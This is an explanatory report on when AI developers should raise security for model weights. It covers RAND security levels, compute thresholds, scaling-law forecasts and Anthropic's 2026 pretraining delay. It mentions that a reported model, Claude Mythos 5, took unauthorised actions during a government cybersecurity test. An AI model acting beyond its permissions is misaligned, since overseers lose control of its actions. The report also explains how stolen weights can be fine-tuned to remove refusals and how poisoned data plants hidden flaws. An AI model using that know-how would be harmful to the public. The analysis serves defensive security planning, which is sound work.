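# Triggers for model weight security: training compute, effective compute, frontier margins and capability tests

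## Model weights, attackers and security levels

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers and predicts the next word through a very long series of multiplications and additions using its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them can use and alter the model without the consent of the company that trained it. Weight security means keeping copies of the weights from getting out.

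Strong protection costs money and slows research, so developers don't give every model the same amount of it. They therefore need triggers, which are conditions set in advance that require a stated level of protection once a model meets them. Some triggers are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Others use effective compute, which adjusts that number for improvements in algorithms. Others use a model's distance from the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at the time, or tests for dangerous abilities, such as giving significant help to someone making a biological weapon. Whichever trigger it uses, a developer must choose its protection before it knows what the training run will produce.

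### What a thief gets

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from RAND (2024), a report by a US research organisation on how attackers might steal model weights. RAND argues for guarding the weights above everything else because they condense all the expensive inputs to a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only two further things: computing power to run the model, and the architecture, which is the layout of layers that the weights fit into. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These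 figures are old and newer models differ, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is so wide that this hardly matters.

Stolen weights are also immediately useful, because a thief can run the model and train it further without doing their own research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares them with stolen training methods, which help only a thief who already has chips, data and engineers.

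Because a thief can train a stolen model further, its refusals don't protect against misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the same weights that the thief now holds. The thief can train the model on examples in which harmful questions get full answers until the refusals fade. In a conference talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working on the highest grade of weight security, said that losing these safety measures is much worse than losing intellectual property (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She asserted this without testing it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, offers some indirect evidence that refusals can be separated from abilities. It describes "helpful-only" models, versions without built-in safeguards that companies commonly keep for staff and testers. A model can therefore have the abilities without the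 refusals, at least when the people who trained it produce that version.

Other safeguards are separate from the weights. Developers run classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), ban accounts and watch for suspicious use on their own servers, so these safeguards don't protect a stolen copy of the model. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but the generally available Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have those of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only.

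Theft of model weights is also worse than unauthorised use because it can't be undone. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at outside vendors had obtained a key to its programming interface. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights. A company can't revoke stolen weights on someone else's machine the way it can cancel a key. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

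### From pretraining to release

A training run begins with pretraining. The weights start random, the model tries to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and each error changes the weights slightly. For a large model, this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The developer has to reserve those chips, so it plans roughly how much computation the run will use before training starts, but it doesn't know in any detail what the finished model will be able to do.

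Machines fail during long training runs, so the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. A checkpoint counts as a model for security purposes, because a late one may be nearly as good as the final version and a thief could finish training it.

Post-training comes next and turns the text predictor into something people can use. The model learns to follow instructions, refuse some of them, reason at length before answering, and use tools such as a web browser. Some of this is fine-tuning on worked examples, and some is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Abilities can rise a good deal at this stage, which is a problem for any trigger based only on pretraining. People other than the developer can also raise a model's abilities after pretraining. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out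 that fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act in steps) are relatively cheap, and that small teams could use them to make public base models more capable. The same should hold for a stolen model.

Developers then test the model for dangerous abilities, usually on late checkpoints or on the candidate for release. These capability evaluations depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything the model can do. Testing also creates new weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists models that developers train to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour, and models given extra training on, for example, biological data to show how dangerous a determined user could make them. By the time developers have the test results, the weights have existed for a while in several copies, some of them more hazardous than the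 product.

Release further multiplies the copies of a model's weights. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, public access through a programming interface, and installation on a customer's own machines. A developer may also publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model "open-weight", and then there is nothing left to secure. Other models are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists internal-only models that the company uses for research and for producing training data. None of them was then more capable than its best public model, but a future one could be. A rule that applies only at release would miss these internal models.

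### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the resources an attacker can put into a single operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can likely stop attacks in the category with the same number. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. The last column gives one example measure per level, taken from a long list.

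| Level | Attacker it should stop | People, time and budget | A measure that is new at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights sit only on servers, never on laptops |
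| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Authorised staff reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave |
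| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | Except in production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

Moving from SL2 to SL3 adds protection against employees. SL2 security relies on staff being honest, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates only because guarding against either costs about the same.

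At SL4, the defender no longer relies on software at the critical points. Hardware caps the rate of outgoing data, which works because we
files are so large. If the file were two terabytes and the hardware let out one megabyte per second, copying it would take about 23 days without interruption, giving the defenders a long time to notice. The experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and little inconvenience, while others thought it ineffective and severely disruptive to legitimate work.

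RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the top states, a weaker phrase than it uses for the other four levels, and in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to reach. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but their opinions on the upper levels ranged from the view that the SL3 list would stop everybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. At every level, strength against one route of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, so a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly guarded server defeats the other protections.

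AI is also changing what attackers in each category can do, because the categories are defined by people, time and money, and AI changes what attackers can accomplish with them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 made hacking ability far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit. If a novice with $1,000 can now do what used to take a professional several weeks, the 2024 list of SL1 measures no longer stops the attackers it was meant to stop. The definitions of the security levels can stay the same, but the measures under them have to get stricter.

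### Where the leading developers stand

Most public estimates of developers' security levels are informed guesses by outsiders. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which fails the SL2 measure in the table.

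The best recent estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, with some measures from SL4. The evidence for the SL4 measures comes mainly from Anthropic, which allows only approved programs to run on certain systems and limits outgoing data. SL4 requires that limit to be enforced in hardware, but Anthropic so far enforces it in the network. There is less evidence about other companies. An undated post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2, accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it has implemented SL2, and finds xAI's claim to be safe from motivated non-state thieves very implausible. The SL3 estimate may therefore fit Anthropic, the best-documented company, better than the industry as a whole.

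It is slightly generous to say that even Anthropic meets SL3. The company protects its most capable models under the ASL-3 Security Standard, which it put into effect with *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, that standard covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. SL3 is supposed to stop some of those insiders. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of protecting against all these attackers.

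In the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported building prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks, mostly to find out how much these measures would reduce productivity. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but says it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Nothing here suggests that any company could currently stop a determined attack by a leading state.

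### Triggers and the four questions

The security levels describe how to stop a given attacker. RAND deliberately does not specify which models need which level. It suggests only that developers might match the measures to each model's assessed risk, or apply them by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. A trigger is a rule that links models to levels. An invented example is "if training uses more than 10^26 operations, hold the weights at SL3", where an operation is a floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Four questions help to judge any rule of this form.

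A trigger should be measurable, ideally so that an outsider with the developer's records would reach the same answer as the developer. That is much easier when the trigger is a count of training operations than when it is a judgment about whether a model gives "significant help" to a weapon-maker.

A security trigger can fire on a harmless model and restrict researchers needlessly. It can also miss a dangerous model, leaving the weights with defences meant only for amateur attackers. The second failure is worse, because a developer can relax needless protection later but can't recall stolen weights. That is a reason to set triggers cautiously, but a rule that fires constantly will lose the support of the people who have to follow it.

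A developer that would rather not pay for SL4 has an incentive to stay below the threshold. It might leave some computation out of the count, stop training just before reaching the threshold, or put little effort into testing the model. This can happen without bad faith, because people under commercial pressure tend to judge in their own favour where a rule leaves room for judgment.

A trigger for stronger security needs to be applied early, because the weights are worth stealing from the later checkpoints onwards and the measures at the higher security levels can take years to put in place. A developer knows its planned training compute before the run begins, but it can get a capability test result only after it has trained something to test.

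## Why protection must be chosen before a model can be tested

The first checkpoints of a pretraining run are close to worthless, because anyone who stole them would still have to pay for almost all of the training. The value of the weights then rises gradually, and there is no particular day on which they become worth stealing. Suppose a run costs $100 million in computing (an invented figure). A thief who copies the weights a tenth of the way through needs another $90 million to finish training, so the theft saves very little. Halfway through, the remaining cost is $50 million, and at nine-tenths it is $10 million. RAND's strongest class of attacker has up to $1 billion for a single operation, so a leading state could afford any of these amounts.

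Unfinished weights are also more useful than their performance suggests. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, and the model improves noticeably as they do so. A thief can do the same to a mid-run copy with a fairly short period of extra training. A checkpoint meant for restarting a crashed run normally also holds the optimiser's state, a set of running averages that help determine the next adjustments, which makes it easy to resume training. The thief doesn't need the developer's data, though worse data will give a worse model. Someone without many chips can't finish a frontier run, but can still fine-tune a late checkpoint into something usable.

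### What a serious test needs

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. If a tester asks it how to grow a virus, it may well produce more questions, because the input looks like part of an exam paper. Tests for dangerous abilities mostly measure whether a model can do harder tasks, such as guiding a novice through a long laboratory procedure or breaking into a computer by trying commands and adapting to the results. These tasks require the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools, and it learns most of this in post-training.

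Testers can briefly fine-tune a checkpoint partway through training and test the result. A high score would be a real warning, but a low score is only weak evidence that the finished model will lack dangerous capabilities, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the checkpoint could do and training isn't finished.

Company policies still mostly tie protection to tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that developers promise stronger weight security when a model approaches a capability threshold. This wording lets a developer start preparing for the next model if the last one came close to the threshold. That works as long as the last model's test results predict the next model's abilities reasonably well, which is least likely when the next training run is much larger or uses new methods.

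Delaying an expensive decision until a cheap test is done makes sense only if the decision will still be open when the result comes in. If somebody copies the weights in the meantime, it's too late to protect them.

### How long security takes to build

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of requirements from the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry nonprofit that Thiergart co-leads. The draft, dated March 2026, starts with the items that take longest to prepare, namely facilities, hardware and the organisation's own capabilities, which Thiergart and colleagues say "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent". Its goals are to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a company that has made these preparations activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Task Force exists to get companies to start early, and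 nobody has yet built such a system and timed it.

The building requirements make the long lead times believable. Every machine with network access to the protected weights must be in a room that meets US government standards for handling secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and shielding must keep radio signals from leaking out. Builders are supposed to include that shielding from the start where practicable, which rules out most existing data centres.

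Securing the chips may be even harder. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the host computer or physically attacks the hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so an AI company has to approach chip makers while they are still designing the chips.

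The draft also sorts staff into five tiers of vetting and lets only the top tier enter the protected rooms unescorted, always in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

The draft has its own timing problem. It applies to "covered models", meaning frontier models that pass capability thresholds chosen by the company, but it requires them to be trained inside "weight enclaves", isolated areas that run only approved and signed code. By the time a model passes a threshold, some of its training has already happened. The company therefore has to either treat the model as covered from the start, based on a forecast, or move it into an enclave later and accept that earlier checkpoints had weaker protection.

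SL5 is the extreme case, and there is less evidence about how long a single step lower on the scale takes. If the outside estimates from May 2025 and mid-2026 are both right, frontier companies took about a year to get from SL2 to SL3. The step from SL3 to SL4 should take longer because some SL4 measures need new hardware, so one year can serve as an optimistic assumption.

### A dated example

A hypothetical developer protects its weights at SL3 and would want SL4 if its next model turned out to be dangerous. It approves the training run on 1 October 2026, starts pretraining on 4 January 2027 and finishes sixteen weeks later, on 26 April. In this example, the first checkpoint worth stealing appears at the halfway point, 1 March. The developer then needs six weeks of post-training to get a version fit for serious tests and two weeks to run them, so it has results on 21 June. It releases the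 model on 2 August. This schedule is fairly fast compared with that of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished pretraining in August 2022 and released in March 2023.

The table shows when SL4 would be ready, depending on which event makes the developer start work on it. "Exposed" means the time after 1 March 2027 when the weights have only SL3 protection. The six-month columns describe a developer that has already done the slow preparation.

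| Event that starts the work | Date | SL4 ready after 12 months | Exposed | SL4 ready after 6 months | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the run | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Oct 2027 | 7 months | 1 Apr 2027 | 1 month |
| Start of pretraining | 4 Jan 2027 | 4 Jan 2028 | 10 months | 4 Jul 2027 | 4 months |
| First meaningful test result | 21 Jun 2027 | 21 Jun 2028 | nearly 16 months | 21 Dec 2027 | nearly 10 months |
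| Release | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 | 17 months | 2 Feb 2028 | 11 months |

In every row of the table, the upgrade finishes late. If the upgrade takes twelve months, the developer would have to start it by 1 March 2026, seven months before it approves the run. A trigger based on planned compute comes earlier than a test, but still not early enough if the company applies it only to the run it is considering. The company would have to apply it to its forecast of next year's runs.

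Starting the count on 1 March makes little difference to the exposure. Even if the weights have no value to a thief until pretraining ends on 26 April, a developer that waits for the test result leaves them exposed for nearly fourteen months, rather than nearly sixteen. Most of the delay comes from the year spent building the protection.

The developer could shorten the exposure by keeping the weights encrypted and offline after a bad test result until SL4 is ready. The weights would still have been exposed for the sixteen weeks between 1 March and 21 June, and few companies would willingly shelve their best model for a year. Stolen weights lose commercial value as rivals catch up, but their usefulness to someone trying to make a weapon doesn't fall in the same way, because the weapon hasn't become any harder to make.

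### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

A developer that can't finish its security work sooner can start training later. Anthropic chose this in November 2026. Its chief executive had already argued that autumn, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for slowing capability growth so that risk prevention has time to keep up. A second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether, but proposed principles for a law to slow it down and described steps that Anthropic was taking on its own.

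Anthropic decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, according to a paragraph of Amodei's essay reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that he may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

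That paragraph gives the purpose of the security work, but it doesn't list the measures or name a level to reach. A plausible guess is that it means the isolated workflows Anthropic was prototyping in October. Six weeks is far too short to construct a shielded building or obtain a new kind of chip. In the example above, a six-week delay would move the first valuable checkpoint from 1 March to 12 April and cut the exposure by six weeks. That is a lot if the upgrade is nearly finished, but very little if the company has only just begun it.

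Much of Anthropic's work continues, including research and development. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the current models remain available and that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment and other work.

Johnson's article confuses separate decisions by treating the six-week delay to pretraining as a delay to the release of a finished model. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and it held back the full internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Neither step does much to prevent theft, because the weights already exist. Delaying pretraining does help, because there are no new weights to steal until the run starts.

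Companies can interrupt training when they want to. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so earlier in the year, but only in reaction to events. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August.

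Amodei calls the six-week November delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is presumably small because research continues during the delay, so the later run can use what the company has learned.

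The two numbers are compatible, and neither measures weight security. The delay is worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to finish protections that its next model would otherwise have lacked, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day. It will achieve almost nothing if the protections aren't ready in January and the run starts anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was spending its computing power on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced this publicly would probably lead somebody to blow the whistle. The risk of exposure is somewhat reassuring, but a published security level that Anthropic had to reach before starting the run would be better.

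Amodei's proposals for legislation have a similar gap. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve correspondingly. A model can't have reached a threshold before its training starts, so a regulator would need either a forecast of its capabilities or a way to stop the run partway. Amodei also proposes requiring companies to complete a risk assessment, including security, each time they begin training a new frontier model, which fits the timing better. Lifland supports this requirement, though he would rather slow AI down by capping the computing power used for AI research than by tying permission to safety measures.

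### Raising protection during a run

A developer might fairly argue that early checkpoints are too weak to matter, so it can begin training under its existing protection and tighten it as the model improves. Suppose a sixteen-week run uses ten times the compute of the company's last model. A checkpoint will match the old model's compute after a tenth of the run, or about eleven days. If the run uses only three times the compute, this takes just over five weeks. Before a checkpoint reaches that point, a thief would usually do better to steal the old model, which is complete and has the same protection.

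These figures are rough. Better algorithms bring the date forward, and a bigger model that has so far processed little text may be worse than its compute suggests, which pushes the date back. But the general pattern is awkward for the developer, because the checkpoints of a more ambitious run overtake the company's existing models sooner.

The harmless weeks help only if the developer can use them to raise its protection. During that time, a company can cut the number of people with access, require two people to approve any copying, or lower the cap on outgoing data. It can't install shielding around a working cluster in the same way. Moving a run into one of Thiergart and colleagues' weight enclaves would be even more disruptive. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and transfers above the limit on outgoing data have to travel on encrypted physical media, so a run spread over several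 sites might not be able to continue. Interactive coding is also forbidden inside, so the engineers would have to get their training software tested and signed before the move.

Stronger protection in March also doesn't undo what happened in January. An intruder who broke in under the weaker protection may still have a hidden way in, and old copies of the weights may remain on machines that nobody moved. Thiergart and colleagues worry about sabotage as well as theft. They want companies to screen all outside data before it enters the system, because an attacker can plant material in it that gives the finished model a hidden flaw. If the model has already trained on that material, a later security upgrade won't remove the flaw. The developer would have to find it or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

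The practical signal for when to add protection is the amount of training completed, which the developer can measure during the run. Tests after training come too late, and tests during training can miss a lot. The developer could also plan to pause the run at a set amount of effective compute and continue only once the new protection is working.

So starting at a lower security level and tightening later is reasonable for a developer that has already built and rehearsed the next level, can switch to it before the checkpoints become valuable, and has good reason to think no intruder is already in its systems. In the example, if the switch takes three weeks, the company can start at SL3 on 4 January, begin switching on 8 February and reach SL4 by 1 March. This spares its engineers eight weeks of stricter rules, which may well help them, since they are likely to be fixing many problems in the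 first weeks of the run. The company still has to pay for building SL4 before it knows whether the model needs it.

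## Raw training compute: how it is counted and what it predicts

A raw compute threshold is a trigger set at a fixed number of training operations, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Its main advantage is that a developer can work out before training whether a run will cross it. The developer in the example above couldn't test its model until June 2027, but it could have calculated how many operations the run would use before approving the run in October 2026.

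### Two ways of counting

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. To predict a token, the chips multiply each weight by a number and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the training budget in the paper.

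The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second at 40% utilisation. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

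This cluster passes 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29. Even an optimistic security upgrade takes months, so a trigger that fires only when the running total crosses the threshold comes too late. The trigger must therefore use planned compute. The European Commission (2025) takes this approach in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Developers should estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts, then monitor actual use in case plans change. A 25-day run on this cluster would stay under 10^26 FLOP, but an extra week would take it over.

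The guidelines allow either method and accept an error of 30%. A run reported at 8 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than 10^26. The error matters only for runs close to a threshold.

The two methods can differ by much more than 30%, however, as one of the Commission's own worked examples suggests. For an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours of training on NVIDIA H100 chips, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To reach that total with 6ND, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens. The model is probably Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts 9 trillion tokens and gets 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the Commission's figure. An outsider can't tell from the totals whether the gap arose because the chips ran far below 50% utilisation or because they spent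 much of their time on work that the formula leaves out, such as running larger models for the small one to imitate.

### What is hard to count

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, but the European Commission asks developers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

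| Compute spent on | Does it count under the guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier weights that the developer builds on or merges in | Yes |
| Experiments that fail, or that only teach the staff something | No |
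| Training reward models, which score a model's answers | No |
| Training a larger model that a smaller one learns to imitate | No |
| Capability and safety tests | No |

Sparse models cause the largest ambiguity. In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the weights. A hypothetical model might have 1 trillion parameters, with 50 billion active for each token, and be trained on 20 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP if N counts only the active parameters and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if it counts all of them. The first figure is below the European threshold, and the second is more than ten times the threshold.

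*ÜberWeb* counts training compute using active parameters. This is the right count for compute because it covers every operation that trained any expert. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) recommends including the compute for every expert, because the model's performance depends on all of them, but a higher figure would include operations that never took place. The active count may still understate what the model can do.

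Reinforcement learning compute is harder to predict than pretraining compute because the model generates its own training data, and the developer doesn't know in advance how many attempts it will need or how long they will be. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes up to 6N more. For a model the size of Meta's, generating and training on a trillion tokens would take up to about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of its pretraining compute.

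*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote in 2025 with policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. The compute for reasoning training (reinforcement learning and related methods that teach a model to work through problems) had since grown roughly tenfold every three to five months. Growth that fast can't last long, but it led Epoch AI to expect that reasoning training would soon take up most of the compute in frontier training.

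Synthetic data is text that a model generates for training. According to Epoch AI, generating it took about 25% of the pretraining compute for Microsoft's phi-4, which is an extreme case. Under the rule on discarded samples, a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100, which can make a big difference to the total.

"Failed runs" can mean abandoned experiments or crashed runs. If a developer tries a new method, learns that it doesn't work and deletes the weights, the compute doesn't count. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a checkpoint, the same model continues, and the natural reading is that only the operations that produced the surviving weights count.

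When a developer trains an existing model further, the compute already used to train it counts toward the total. If the old model used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the new training uses another 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so a fairly small new run takes the model over 10^26. This is easy enough to add up when one company did all the training, but harder when, as Hooker points out, a developer starts from a model that somebody else released, perhaps without publishing its compute.

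### From compute to loss

The total number of operations used to train a model predicts its loss very well. Loss measures how badly the model guesses the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the training loss is the average over a large amount of text.

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A common form is:

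L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that training can't remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from small runs. The formula assumes that the developer divides its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text, and keeps the type of data and the training method the same.

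Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that E is 1.70, α is 0.15, and a run of 10^24 FLOP reaches a loss of 2.00. The part of the loss that training can still reduce is 2.00 − 1.70 = 0.30. Ten times the compute multiplies that part by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, so the loss falls to 1.91 at 10^25 FLOP and 1.85 at 10^26. Each further tenfold increase removes the same proportion of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gains get smaller.

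These curves can predict loss well beyond the range of compute they were fitted to. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to small models of particle-physics data, trained with at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and then predicted the loss of five models that used up to 113 times as much compute as the largest of these. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. That is very accurate for such a long extrapolation, though percentages of loss make the errors look slightly less important than they are. In the language example above, the last tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, so an error of 0.66% would be about a fifth of that improvement.

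### From loss to a dangerous ability

A fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.85 means the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from about 13.5% to 15.7%. Loss is an average over everything from punctuation to virology, so it doesn't show where the model improved. Knowledge that matters for a weapon might appear in only a tiny share of the training text, and a large change in loss on that share would barely affect the average.

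Long tasks are even harder to forecast, because steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. Suppose a task has twenty steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of its attempts. At 90% per step it finishes 12%, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example of a sudden jump in performance. Smaller versions scored close to zero, and performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from all-or-nothing scoring and would disappear if testers gave partial credit. That may well be true, but all-or-nothing scoring is often the relevant kind. For example, a procedure for making a pathogen is of little use if it fails at a late step.

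Recent studies have tried to measure how well compute or loss predicts scores on particular tasks. The least encouraging, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), reanalysed existing data and found that task performance followed a clean linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely.

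Forecasts are more accurate when they extrapolate over a smaller range of compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) used runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points. The fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing because their results were noisy. This is reasonable for an ordinary benchmark, but a model that is only starting to show a dangerous ability would score in that excluded range.

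*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts across larger gaps in compute, using models trained with less compute to predict the benchmark success rate of the model trained with the most. The forecasts were useful when the smaller models were within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. When the forecasts relied only on models below that range, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable.

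Loss can also help as an intermediate step in predicting capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, describes evidence that models with the same loss have similar capabilities even when their size and architecture differ, as long as their pretraining data is the same. This is useful to a company that keeps its data roughly constant, but not to a regulator comparing several companies, because each trains on different data.

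A security trigger needs something close to an upper limit on how capable a model with a given amount of compute could become after good post-training, whereas the evidence so far concerns the model a developer gets from a particular method. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated such limits from about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and 2,000 new ones. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

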